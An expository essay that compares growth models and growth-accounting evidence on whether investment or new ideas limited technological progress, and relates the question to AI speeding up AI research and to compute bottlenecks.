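# Has technological progress been limited by investment or by new insights? Evidence from the growth literature

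## The question and the concepts it needs

Technological progress is improvement in what people can make from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials. Economists have disagreed for decades about what limited it in the past. Some blame a lack of investment, meaning that societies bought too few machines, paid for too few laboratories, or produced too little to learn much from production. Others blame a lack of new ideas and of people able to find them.

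In this dispute, "investment" can mean ordinary capital (the factories, vehicles and computers firms use to make what they sell), research budgets, or the equipment researchers use, from microscopes to the chips on which AI companies run experiments. A country can have plenty of one and very little of another, so evidence about textile machinery doesn't necessarily show whether laboratories were short of money.

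The old dispute over whether investment or new insights limit technological progress now matters in practice because of AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points to signs over the past year that AI systems speed up AI research. Software is much cheaper to copy than factories, so AI may increase research effort much faster than it increases the supply of factories, laboratories or chips. If a shortage of ideas and people limited past progress, the extra effort should speed up progress a great deal. If a shortage of equipment limited it, the added researchers, whether human or AI, will mostly be waiting to use the same equipment.

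The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in machine ability. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or the process could run short of something that AI does not supply. They also distinguish two feedback loops. In the first, better AI improves algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance and so lead to better AI. In the second, better AI raises economic output, or one company's revenue, and the money buys more chips and data. They expect the loop through the wider economy to be slower.

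How much each loop matters is disputed. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against the common view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research and development (R&D). *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their alternative view, that AI will raise growth mostly by doing ordinary, non-research jobs. Part of their case rests on how much R&D contributed to past growth.

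### Three questions that look like one

Did output grow because workers had more capital or because technology improved? Output can grow through capital when a farmer buys a second tractor, or through technology when a farmer switches to a better seed and harvests more from the same land, labour and tractors. "Investment" here means spending on ordinary capital, such as the tractor.

Even if technology mattered more than capital, it could have come from deliberate research or from investment and production that improved it along the way. Howitt (2004), in *Endogenous Growth, Productivity and Economic Policy*, describes both routes. Firms spend on R&D in the hope of profit, but they also learn from experience how to produce more efficiently, and from their customers' experience how to design better products. Economists call this second route learning by doing. If it accounts for most progress,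 then a finding that technology mattered more than capital does not show that ideas were scarce, because ordinary investment was producing the ideas. Investment also matters for embodied technical change, which is progress that reaches production only when somebody buys new equipment, as when an office has to replace its computers to benefit from a faster processor.

Which route dominated matters for whether more investment can permanently raise growth. In models that rely on learning by doing, as Romer (1990) explains, a country that permanently invests a larger share of its income gets permanently faster technological change, which is called a growth effect. In Romer's own model, the extra investment leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. At most it could have a level effect, a one-off rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. In *Some Thoughts on Capital Accumulation,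 Innovation, and Growth*, Aghion and Howitt (2017) dispute what they call the conventional belief that innovation determines the growth rate and capital affects only the level of output.

The remaining question is whether research itself was limited by a scarcity of people and ideas or of money and equipment. Howitt notes that American companies spent 44.8 percent of their R&D money on pay in 1999, and that R&D also uses laboratories, prototypes and office buildings. "Investment" here means research budgets or research equipment, and a bigger budget doesn't always mean more equipment. It buys more if somebody makes the equipment, but if trained virologists are scarce, much of the money may go into paying the existing ones more.

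Someone could consistently believe that technology mattered more than machines for output, that it came from deliberate research, and that a lack of equipment held research back. That person would emphasize ideas when explaining output and investment when explaining what limited research. The distinction is even less clear at AI companies, because the same chip is ordinary capital when it serves paying customers and research equipment when it runs an experiment.

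### Measuring output, technology and research

If five bakers with one oven make 1,000 loaves a day, output per worker is 200 loaves. The oven is capital, and buying a second one for the same five bakers raises capital per worker, which is called capital deepening. If the bakers instead make 1,200 loaves with the same oven and hours by doing the steps in a better order, total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by 20 percent.

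TFP is output relative to all measured inputs. Economists calculate its growth by taking output growth and subtracting the growth in capital and labour, each weighted by its importance in production. The remainder includes the effects of everything they didn't measure, so TFP is only a rough stand-in for technology. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that some of the TFP growth they measure may come from moving resources to better uses rather than from invention.

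Any number of bakeries can use the same recipe at once, but two cannot use the same oven at once. Economists call the recipe nonrival, and this property matters a great deal for growth. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, which saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. It consists of a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar dissolved in water in the right proportions. One parent's use of the formula does not stop others from using it.

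Jones illustrates the consequence with a computer factory. A firm can double its output by building an identical factory with identical workers and materials, without having to invent the computer again. Since doubling the rival inputs doubles output, doubling the stock of useful ideas as well must more than double it. The code for the first spreadsheet makes any number of workers more productive, while an additional computer helps only one. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, because everyone can use the same ideas at once.

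Research effort, written S, is the quantity of research input. Bloom and colleagues measure it by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year where such workers earn $100,000 has the effort of 100 researchers. If its budget and the wage both double, the effort is still 100. The division matters because spending rises with wages in a growing economy, so raw spending would make research look less productive even if a constant number of researchers were producing constant growth. However, S is the number of researchers the money could hire, whether it was spent on people or on microscopes, so S alone can't show which of the two was scarce.

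An idea production function links this effort to technological growth. A common form is

growth of A = θ S^λ A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Proofreading gives the flavour of the other two symbols. Two proofreaders with the same manuscript will mark many of the same errors, so doubling the proofreaders less than doubles the errors found. That is λ (returns to simultaneous effort) below 1. And the errors that survive a first pass are the hard ones to spot, so the second pass yields less for the same work, which is β (rising difficulty) above 0.

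If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling research effort today raises the growth rate of technology by about 41 percent. If β is 1, then once technology has doubled, a given effort produces half the growth rate it did before, so research productivity (the growth rate of technology divided by research effort) has halved. To keep technology growing steadily, effort must grow at β/λ times the rate of technology. With these values, technology growth of 2 percent a year requires research effort to grow by 4 percent a year indefinitely. If β were 0, a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth, and a permanent increase in their number would have a growth effect.

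Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark for λ but say there is no consensus on the right value. They also expect more duplication if a society tried to double its research within a year than if it expanded gradually. AI could cause such a sudden expansion, so a λ based on decades of slow growth in research may be too high.

### When one input caps the others

If a taxi firm has only one car, going from one driver to ten will not bring in ten times the business. The car is a bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others achieves little. Whether a scarce input becomes a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. For example, if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of equipment, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of equipment to researchers by σ percent.

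Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula to combine compute and intellectual labour in AI research. With equal weights on equipment K and researchers L, it reads

research output = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

and at σ = 1 it becomes the square root of K times L. Set both inputs to 1, so that output is 1, then raise researchers tenfold and leave equipment alone. If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. More researchers shrink the 0.05 towards zero, but the 0.5 belongs to the equipment and stays put, so output can never pass 2.

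| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

If equipment is held fixed, adding researchers can raise output only up to a ceiling when σ is below 1, but without limit when σ is above 1. A σ below 1 does not by itself mean that progress is about to stall, because the ceiling can be far off. At σ = 0.8, it is 16 times the original output, and a hundredfold increase in researchers raises output to only a third of that. At σ = 0.5, extra researchers soon add little. Once their number has risen tenfold, doubling it again raises output from 1.8 to 1.9 times its original level, while doubling the equipment instead raises it to 3.3 times.

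These figures measure research output, which the idea production function then converts into growth in technology. If λ is 0.5, multiplying research output by 1.8 makes technology grow about 1.35 times as fast as before. That is a modest gain from ten times as many researchers, and any rise in the difficulty of finding ideas reduces it.

Whitfill and Wu give arguments for and against the idea that more or better thinking can replace experiments in AI research. It might, since researchers can choose their experiments more carefully or run them at small scale. But ideas eventually need testing, and the tests may take a lot of compute however clever the researcher is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also allows that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, and so a bottleneck.

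The elasticity between tasks can differ from the elasticity between people and machines within a task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks with σ below 1 between them, which they call weak links. Even with unlimited output of every task but one, the remaining task would limit total output. Within a single task, however, a machine can replace a person completely. Both can be true of research. For example, computers invert matrices (a routine step in many calculations) very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

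### What each kind of evidence can answer

Growth accounting splits the growth of output per worker into capital deepening and TFP, so it is relevant to comparing capital, in the ordinary sense, with technology. But it is arithmetic and does not reveal causes. If a new engine makes railways worth building, growth accounting attributes the growth from added track and carriages to capital deepening, although nobody would have laid the track without the engine. Aghion and Howitt make the general point that innovation attracts investment by raising the return on capital.

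Economists can compare countries and decades to test whether places that invest more, or do more research, also grow faster. The results are harder to interpret because richer places can afford more of both. Howitt stresses that firms in one country build on research from others, so economists may learn little about what drives the world's technology from a small country's own research budget.

Measures of research productivity compare the growth of a particular technology, such as the yield of a crop, with the research effort aimed at it. They can be used to estimate β if a value of λ is assumed. They concern research budgets, and because the usual measure of effort combines people and equipment, they don't show which of the two was in short supply.

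Sudden shocks are better for isolating the effect of a single research input. When a war, a funding cut or a wave of migration changes one input and leaves the others roughly unchanged, the aftermath gives some idea of how much that input contributed. But it is hard to generalize from these episodes to research as a whole, because they tend to be local and brief, and a field that gains scientists may be taking them from another.

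The cost record of a single technology, such as solar panels, gives some evidence about whether progress came from research or from production. Research and production usually grew over the same years, however, so a smooth fall in cost is consistent with either explanation. Economic history can sometimes establish the order of events and show whether a workable idea came before the money and machinery needed to use it, or after. There are few such cases, though, and historians choose them knowing how they ended.

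Only the record of AI research directly concerns chips and AI researchers, and therefore the σ between them. That record is short and covers a handful of companies, which keep most of the useful numbers private. Cunningham and colleagues list no available data on the computing power these companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

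## What growth models say about capital and research

A growth model is a small set of equations for how an economy's output, capital and technology change over time. Economists use it to work out what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same, which never happens in a real economy. The main models differ in what they predict when a country permanently doubles the share of its output that it invests in ordinary capital, and when it permanently doubles its research effort. Either change might raise the growth rate permanently (a growth effect) or raise the level of output without permanently changing its growth rate (a level effect).

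### Capital, with technology from outside

In an older model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, so a factory with no spare machine has no use for another worker. Until the workers run out, a country's growth is proportional to the share of output it invests. If each unit of yearly output takes 3 units of capital and the country invests 12 percent of its output, capital and output can both grow by 4 percent a year.

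Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), objected that the main conclusions depended on the fixed proportions. Unless the investment share happened to match the growth of the labour force exactly, the economy would pile up either unemployed workers or idle machines. He let firms choose how much capital to use per worker, which gives the equation

change in k = i f(k) − n k

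where k is capital per worker, f(k) is output per worker, i is the share of output invested and n is the growth rate of the labour force. The first term is the new capital each year. The second is the capital it takes to equip the new workers as well as the old ones. Solow counts output after firms have replaced what wore out, so i covers only net additions to capital.

The mechanism is diminishing returns. A carpenter's first power saw makes a huge difference, but the fourth is rarely used. Each increase in capital per worker, k, therefore adds less output and less new investment than the last, while the cost of equipping new workers rises in proportion to k. At some level of k, investment just covers that cost. Capital per worker rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above, so the economy settles there and income per head stops growing.

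Growth can continue if technology improves, and Solow assumed that it does, at a steady rate set outside the model. If technology makes each worker count for 2 percent more every year, output per worker eventually grows by 2 percent a year too, whatever the investment share.

Suppose a country doubles the share of output it invests from 9 to 18 percent. Its capital share is 1/3, which means that 1 percent more capital raises output by a third of a percent. Its labour force grows by 1 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, so output grows by 3 percent a year in the long run. At an investment share of 9 percent, capital keeps pace with output when it equals three years' output, since 9 percent of output is then 3 percent of the capital stock. At 18 percent, capital settles at six years' output. Capital per worker has to more than double to get there, because output rises as well. It ends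 up 2.83 times as high as it would have been, and output per worker ends up 1.41 times as high (the cube root of 2.83).

Doubling i therefore raises output per worker by 41 percent, and growth then returns to 2 percent. In Solow's model, income per head is proportional to i raised to the power α/(1−α), where α is the capital share. If α is 1/3, the exponent is 1/2, so doubling i multiplies income per head by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The model doesn't include research, so it can't be used to predict the effect of doubling research effort.

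Reaching that higher level can take a long time. Grossman and Helpman (1993), in *Endogenous Innovation in the Theory of Growth*, accept that capital accumulation was important in Japan and western Europe after the war, and more recently in Korea and Singapore. They think that technology sustains growth in the long run, but that a country with little capital can grow for a long time by adding more.

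Solow also found an exception in an example where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2. Output per unit of capital then never falls below a certain floor, however much capital there is. Suppose the floor is 0.2 units of output a year. A country that invests 10 percent of its output will increase its capital by at least 2 percent a year forever. If its labour force grows by 1 percent a year, growth in income per head tends towards 1 percent a year without any improvement in technology, and doubling the investment share would raise that to 3 percent. Grossman and Helpman recount that growth theorists of the time generally ruled this out by assuming that the return on capital falls to zero as capital per worker rises. Grossman and Helpman agree with that assumption, since land, natural resources and raw labour are more or less fixed, and adding machines to make the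 same goods by the same methods would surely bring diminishing returns.

### When investment creates the technology

Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1962 that technology improves as a by-product of investment. A firm that installs new machinery learns from installing and running it, and the lessons leak out to everyone else. A simple way to write this is

A = K^φ

where K is the whole economy's capital and φ is the percentage by which technology rises when that capital rises by 1 percent. "Investment" still means ordinary capital here, but now it has two effects, because a new machine produces goods for its owner and also teaches other firms something. The owner ignores this benefit to others when deciding whether to buy.

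If φ is 1, the teaching exactly offsets the diminishing returns. With a constant number of workers, output is then simply proportional to capital, which economists call the AK model:

output = A K

growth of output = i A

A is a constant here, unlike elsewhere in these models. If a unit of capital yields 0.2 units of output a year and the country invests 10 percent of its output, growth is 2 percent. If it invests 20 percent, growth is permanently 4 percent. After 50 years, income is about 2.6 times what it would have been with 10 percent invested, and the gap keeps widening. In Solow's model, the gap never exceeds 41 percent.

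Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986) went further and treated knowledge as an input with increasing marginal productivity, so growth can speed up over time. To keep the model simple, he assumed that firms use knowledge in fixed proportion to their physical capital, which made his equations much like Arrow's. Grossman and Helpman note that other economists got endless growth from capital without any leakage of knowledge, by assuming that the return on capital never falls below some minimum, as in Solow's exception. These economists often counted skills as capital too.

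If φ is below 1, the result changes completely. In the long run, capital grows as fast as technology and the labour force combined, and technology grows at φ times the rate of capital. Putting the two together gives

growth of A = φ n / (1 − φ)

With φ at 0.5 and the labour force growing by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year, whatever the investment share. Arrow's own finding, that output per head grows faster where the population grows faster, falls under this case.

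But the level effect can be very large. With φ at 0.5 and a capital share of 1/3, 1 percent more capital raises output by a third of a percent directly and by another third through technology. Returns still diminish, but slowly. Doubling the investment share eventually makes output per worker four times as high. So investment could matter a great deal for living standards even if it had no effect on the long-run growth rate.

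Romer turned against this approach four years later. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), he complains that it treats the ratio between investment and learning as a fact of nature and leaves no room for firms that do research on purpose. It also requires that everything a firm learns become available to other firms, because a market of many small competing firms could not last if firms could keep even part of what they learned. He included his own earlier model in the criticism. In that model, a firm that wanted to double its output had to double its research results along with its machines, although a design works as well in two factories as in one. In *Capital, Labor, and Productivity*, also from 1990, he recalls that this assumption had seemed "a harmless short cut", and he withdraws his claim that capital drives long-run growth, partly because of cross-country regressions.

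### When only skilled people do research

In Romer's 1990 model, firms pay for research because they expect to profit from it, which requires some market power. Suppose a company spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a hard disk, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of the factory and the workers, nothing is left to pay for the design. A patent lets the company charge enough to cover the design as well.

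The patent covers only half of what the design is good for, though. It stops a rival from making the same disk, but it does not stop the rival's engineers from reading the patent and learning something that helps with a different product. An engineer today, Romer points out, gets more done than one with the same schooling a century ago, because today's engineer can draw on a hundred years of solved problems. His equation for technology is

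growth of A = θ S

where S is the amount of human capital in research, meaning people weighted by their education and training. It is the idea production function with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0.

Doubling research effort therefore doubles the growth rate permanently. Output falls at first because the extra researchers leave ordinary production, but growth of 4 percent instead of 2 soon makes up the loss. Having more skilled people also raises growth, as does opening up to trade with other countries that do research. A country with too few skilled people may do no research and not grow at all.

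Doubling the investment share, by contrast, has the same effect as in Solow's model. With a capital share of 1/3 and research effort unchanged, output per worker ends up 41 percent higher and its long-run growth rate stays the same. Ordinary capital doesn't enter Romer's research equation. He admits that this assumption is an extreme version of a plausible claim, that research relies more on skill and knowledge than manufacturing does.

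In the model, extra capital makes research more profitable but doesn't draw more people into it. Suppose a subsidy makes machines cheaper, and firms install enough of them to raise output by 20 percent. The owner of each design sells machines based on it, and those sales also rise by 20 percent. Profit is a fixed fraction of sales, so at an unchanged interest rate the value of a new design rises by 20 percent, and so does the pay of the people who create designs. But skilled people in ordinary production now have more machines to work with, so their pay rises by 20 percent too. Nobody gains by switching jobs, so the amount of research and the growth rate don't change.

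This result holds for a subsidy to machines, but not for thrift in general. A design is also an investment, though not in ordinary capital, so its future profits are worth more today if people become more patient and the interest rate falls. Research then becomes more profitable relative to production, and it expands.

Permanent growth in Romer's model depends on the assumption that knowledge makes researchers more productive in exactly the proportion that constant growth requires. Romer himself calls unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption because it was convenient and because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. He added that whether they were diminishing was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve.

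### When ideas get harder to find

If Romer's equation were right, growth should have sped up a lot after 1950. Jones (2002) reports that about a quarter of 1 percent of American workers did R&D in 1950, and more than three quarters of 1 percent in 1993. The workforce also grew, and the number of American scientists and engineers in R&D has risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s. A fivefold rise should have raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, but no such increase occurred. According to *Growth Without Scale Effects*, R&D effort also increased in the OECD countries after the war, while growth rates stagnated or fell.

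Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, concluded that the evidence contradicted this prediction of Romer's model and others like it, and he modified the model to fit. The change amounts to letting β be greater than 0, which restores the full equation

growth of A = θ S^λ A^(−β)

Research still creates all the technology, and people still choose how much research to do. But each advance now makes the next one harder.

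The long-run growth rate follows in a couple of steps. For technology to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant. The term S^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of research effort. The term A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of technology. The two cancel when

growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

If research effort grows by 3 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3, technology grows by 1 percent a year. Technology can't grow faster than that for long, because difficulty would rise faster than effort and growth would slow. It can't grow more slowly for long either, because effort would rise faster than difficulty and growth would speed up.

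Research effort can grow faster than the population for a while, as it did after 1950, if a rising share of the workforce does research. That share cannot rise forever, so eventually the number of researchers grows no faster than the population. If λ is 1, technology then grows at the rate of population growth divided by β. Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on factors, such as population growth, that are mostly determined outside the model.

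Doubling research effort S raises growth at first, but growth returns to its old rate as further advances become harder. On the long-run path, technology is proportional to S raised to the power λ/β, so with λ at 1 and β at 3, doubling S multiplies technology by the cube root of 2, a gain of 26 percent. With λ at 0.5, the gain would be only 12 percent. The value of β matters just as much, and measured values differ greatly between technologies.

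Level effects of this kind can still be large and slow enough to look like faster growth. Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, considers what might happen if the world gave more people the chance to become inventors. Many of those who now lack it are women, poor, or live in China and India. Tripling global research would raise incomes by about 40 percent, and a sevenfold increase would raise them by about 90 percent. He estimates this could easily add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century.

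Doubling the investment share in Jones's model raises output per worker by the familiar 41 percent and no more, because research there needs no equipment. In the 2023 slides he also compares his model with Solow's. If output per worker depends on capital per worker with an exponent of 1/3 in one model and on the stock of ideas with the same exponent in the other, doubling either raises it by 26 percent. But population growth dilutes capital per worker, so a country has to keep investing to maintain it. Everybody can use the whole stock of ideas, and a growing population adds to it by supplying more researchers.

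Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young suggested in the late 1990s that growth had stayed flat despite rising research effort because research was spreading over more products, not because ideas were getting harder to find. If the number of researchers and the number of products that need improving both rise fivefold, each product gets as much research as before and improves as fast, so overall growth is constant. If a government then doubles the share of the economy's resources that goes into research, each product gets twice as much, and growth rises permanently. On this view β could be 0 for any given product. Jones says he and his colleagues looked at research product by product to test this objection.

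### When laboratories use capital

Romer's and Jones's researchers need only their own heads and other people's ideas. In practice pay took less than half of American companies' R&D money in 1999, by the figure Howitt gives. Luis Rivera-Batiz and Romer went to the other extreme in 1991 with a version known as the "lab equipment" model. In it, research uses the same mixture of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so that a laboratory in effect buys ordinary output and turns it into designs:

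change in A = b × output spent on research

where b is a constant. A research budget and research equipment come to the same thing in this model, because a bigger budget always buys proportionately more of everything.

That change lets ordinary capital affect the growth rate. Suppose the capital share is again 1/3, the number of workers is constant, and fixed shares of output go to machines and to research. Doubling the share that goes to machines doubles capital relative to technology in the long run, which raises output relative to technology by 26 percent. Research gets the same share of that larger output, so technology grows 26 percent faster permanently, for example at 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent.

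Doubling the share that goes to research raises the growth rate more, by 59 percent, from 2 percent to 3.2. The growth rate doesn't double because there is now less capital for each unit of technology, which reduces output a little. Doubling both shares doubles the growth rate. Neither capital nor research drives growth on its own here, because they are in effect two kinds of capital in an AK model.

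In the lab equipment model, research spending must rise every year to keep growth constant. Economists usually measure research effort as spending divided by the wage, and because wages rise along with output, this measure can stay flat while spending rises. Rising research budgets are therefore not evidence against the model, but a rising number of researchers is, unless the number of products grows at the same rate.

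Howitt and Aghion (1998), in *Capital Accumulation and Innovation as Complementary Factors in Long-Run Growth*, added capital to a model of creative destruction, in which each innovator takes the market from the previous one. In their model, the rate of technological change depends on capital per effective worker, where the number of effective workers is the number of workers multiplied by the level of technology. A subsidy to capital accumulation therefore raises long-run growth. They identify the use of capital in R&D as the key assumption.

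Innovation attracts investment, and in their 2017 paper Aghion and Howitt add that investment also encourages innovation, because a larger capital stock raises a successful innovator's profits and so leads firms to do more research. In a 2007 version, they reduce the model to two curves that plot the growth rate against capital per effective worker.

One curve comes from the Solow model and slopes down. Faster growth in technology adds more effective workers to equip each year, so a given investment share leaves less capital for each of them. The ratio of capital to output settles at i/(n + g), where i is the investment share, n is the growth rate of the labour force and g is the growth rate of technology. If i is 9 percent, n is 1 percent and g is 2 percent, the ratio is 3. If g were 3.5 percent, the ratio would be 2.

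The other curve describes research and slopes up. More capital per effective worker raises output, which enlarges the market for each product. A firm that captures that market with a better version then earns more, while laboratory time and equipment, which it pays for in ordinary output, cost the same as before. Firms therefore do more research, and technology grows faster. The economy ends up where the curves cross because that is the only point where the conditions that investors and innovators assume all hold.

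Doubling the investment share shifts the first curve to the right, since the country can now sustain more capital at any given growth rate. The two curves then cross at a higher point on the research curve, so both capital per effective worker and growth increase. How much growth increases depends on how steep the research curve is. Suppose, for example, that growth is proportional to innovators' profits, and profits are proportional to output per effective worker. With a capital share of 1/3, growth rises from 2 percent to about 2.6 percent. Capital rises from 3 to about 5 years' output, rather than to 6 as in Solow's model, because faster technological growth creates more effective workers to equip.

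A research subsidy shifts the other curve. Suppose it doubles the growth rate at any given amount of capital. Growth then rises from 2 percent to about 3.3 percent, rather than to 4, because technology outpaces capital and capital per effective worker falls. In this model, investment partly limits what research can do, even though research is the direct source of all new technology.

A capital subsidy encourages research when laboratories buy ordinary output, but not in Romer's 1990 model, where they hire only skilled people. In both cases, a subsidy that raises output by 20 percent makes an innovation about 20 percent more valuable. In Romer's model, skilled pay rises by the same 20 percent, so research is no more attractive than before. Laboratories that buy ordinary output have no such rise in cost, so they expand. Real laboratories are somewhere in between. If half their costs were pay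 and half were equipment and supplies, total costs would rise by about 10 percent and research would still become more profitable, though by less. Romer presumed that a less extreme model, in which research is merely more skill-intensive than manufacturing, would have the same basic dynamics as his, but that looks wrong, at least for capital subsidies.

The growth effects in all of these models depend on ideas not getting harder to find, or on the number of products growing fast enough to offset this. Suppose instead that ideas do get harder to find, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 3, and that research effort is measured by the ordinary output laboratories buy. Doubling the investment share initially raises output by 41 percent, and an unchanged share of that output buys 41 percent more research. The extra research raises technology, which raises output and therefore research again, by less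 each time. In the end, technology is 19 percent higher, output per worker is 68 percent higher, and growth returns to its original rate. Because laboratories use equipment, ordinary investment raises output more than it does in Solow's model, but it no longer changes the long-run growth rate.

### The models side by side

All figures in the table assume a capital share of 1/3. A dash means that the model contains no research.

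| Model | Investment share doubles for good | Research effort doubles for good |
|---|---|---|
| Solow (1956) | Output per worker ends 41% higher, growth unchanged | – |
| Learning by doing, φ = 0.5 | Output per worker ends 4 times as high, growth unchanged | – |
| AK, or learning by doing with φ = 1 | Growth doubles permanently | – |
| Romer (1990) | Output per worker ends 41% higher, growth unchanged | Growth doubles permanently |
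| Jones (1995), λ = 1, β = 3 | Output per worker ends 41% higher, growth unchanged | Technology ends 26% higher, growth unchanged |
| Lab equipment (1991) | Growth permanently 26% faster | Growth permanently 59% faster |
| Lab equipment with λ = 1, β = 3 | Output per worker ends 68% higher, growth unchanged | Technology ends 41% higher, growth unchanged |
| Howitt and Aghion (1998) | Growth permanently faster (from 2% to about 2.6% in the example) | Growth permanently faster |

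These similar equations give different answers because each model assumes a different source of steady growth. Jones points out in the 2023 slides that any model of steady growth contains something that grows in proportion to its own size. In the AK model this is capital, in Romer's model it is the stock of ideas, and in Jones's it is the number of people. Solow assumed directly that technology grows this way. Whatever affects the growth of that quantity has a growth effect, and everything else has a level effect. Because the choice of quantity is an assumption, the models alone can't show whether investment or research limited past growth. They do show which measurements would help to decide, and φ, β and the use of equipment in research are among the most important.

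The line between growth effects and level effects is also less sharp than it appears in the table. If β is exactly 0, doubling research effort raises growth permanently. If λ is 1 and β is 0.1, doubling it has only a level effect, but the level ends up about a thousand times higher (2 to the power of 10) and takes an extremely long time to get there, so for practical purposes the two cases are the same. A β of 3 is different, but even then the difference takes time to appear.

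Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year, and that in Jones's model this requires research effort to grow by 3 percent a year. If research effort suddenly doubles, technology growth jumps to 2 percent a year in both Romer's model and Jones's. After 23 years, technology is about 25 percent higher than it would have been without the doubling in Romer's model and about 14 percent higher in Jones's, a difference that could easily be lost in ordinary noise in the data. After a century, it is 2.7 times as high in Romer's model but only 25 percent higher in Jones's.

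## Growth accounting: how much came from capital and how much from technology

Growth accounting compares growth in output per worker with growth in capital per worker over the same period to estimate how much of the output growth came from capital. "Investment" in this evidence mostly means ordinary capital, though economists also consider research budgets when they try to explain the growth that capital doesn't account for.

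American output per worker grew by 1.89 percent a year between 1960 and 2000, in a breakdown that Aghion and Howitt gave in 2007. To work out how much of that came from capital, an economist multiplies the growth of capital per worker by the share of income that goes to the owners of capital:

growth of output per worker = capital share × growth of capital per worker + growth of TFP

With a capital share of 1/3, for example, capital per worker growing by 2.4 percent a year contributes 0.80 percentage points to growth. The remaining 1.09 points are TFP growth. Capital deepening therefore accounts for 42 percent of the growth and TFP for 58 percent. For the average OECD country over the same period, capital accounted for 32 percent and TFP for 68 percent.

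Capital's share of income serves as its weight because a firm in a competitive market keeps renting machines until the last one adds only enough output to cover its rent. If the owners of capital get a third of all income, 1 percent more capital should add about a third of a percent to output. But few markets are that competitive, and the profits of a company with a valuable patent look like income from capital, so the weight on capital may be too high.

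Robert Solow introduced growth accounting in 1957, a year after his growth model. Output per hour in the American private economy roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed one-eighth of the increase to capital and the rest to technical change. He warned that "technical change" meant anything that let the same inputs produce more, including a better-educated workforce, but many economists still took his result as proof that ideas mattered far more than machines.

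### Measuring the inputs more carefully

TFP is a residual, so it includes any growth in inputs that economists fail to measure. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, tried to measure inputs properly and found that growth in capital and labour explained about 97 percent of American output growth between 1945 and 1965. They later lowered this estimate after Edward Denison criticised their adjustment for how intensively firms used their machines, but Jorgenson's later work with finer measures still left a much smaller residual than Solow's.

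One way economists improve these estimates is to weight each group's hours of work by its pay, rather than treating all hours as equal. If a hospital replaces ten hours of a porter's time with ten hours of a surgeon's, its total hours stay the same but its labour input rises.

The same goes for capital. Suppose a firm owns a building and some computers, each worth $1 million, and could earn 7 percent by putting its money elsewhere. The building loses 3 percent of its value a year and the computers lose 30 percent. To be worth owning, the building has to earn $100,000 a year and the computers $370,000. If the firm buys 20 percent more computers, its capital grows by 10 percent when measured by value, but by almost 16 percent when measured by what the capital has to earn. Over the past half-century, firms have shifted towards equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, so measuring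 capital by value understates its growth and attributes too much output growth to TFP.

Official American statistics now include both corrections. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output per hour in private business outside farming grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2025. Capital contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce 0.3, and TFP 0.9. Without the correction for the workforce, TFP's contribution would have been about 1.2 points, or a third larger.

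The residual shrinks as measurement improves, but that doesn't make ideas less important. Growth accounting counts a worker's extra schooling as an input, although much of what schools teach is knowledge that someone had to discover.

### The dispute over East Asia

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan went from poverty to wealth in about a generation, and by the early 1990s many people credited their skill at adopting new technology. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young argued that most of their growth came from using more capital and labor. He estimated that total factor productivity grew by 1.7 percent a year in South Korea and over 2 percent in Hong Kong and Taiwan, respectable but not extraordinary rates. For Singapore he found only 0.2 percent, although output had grown by more than 8 percent a year.

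Singapore had certainly added inputs. In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Paul Krugman drew on Young's earlier work and noted that the employed share of Singapore's population rose from 27 to 51 percent, while investment rose from 11 percent of output to more than 40. Neither increase could be repeated. Krugman compared Singapore's growth to that of the Soviet Union, which had also grown fast by adding inputs until its growth stopped.

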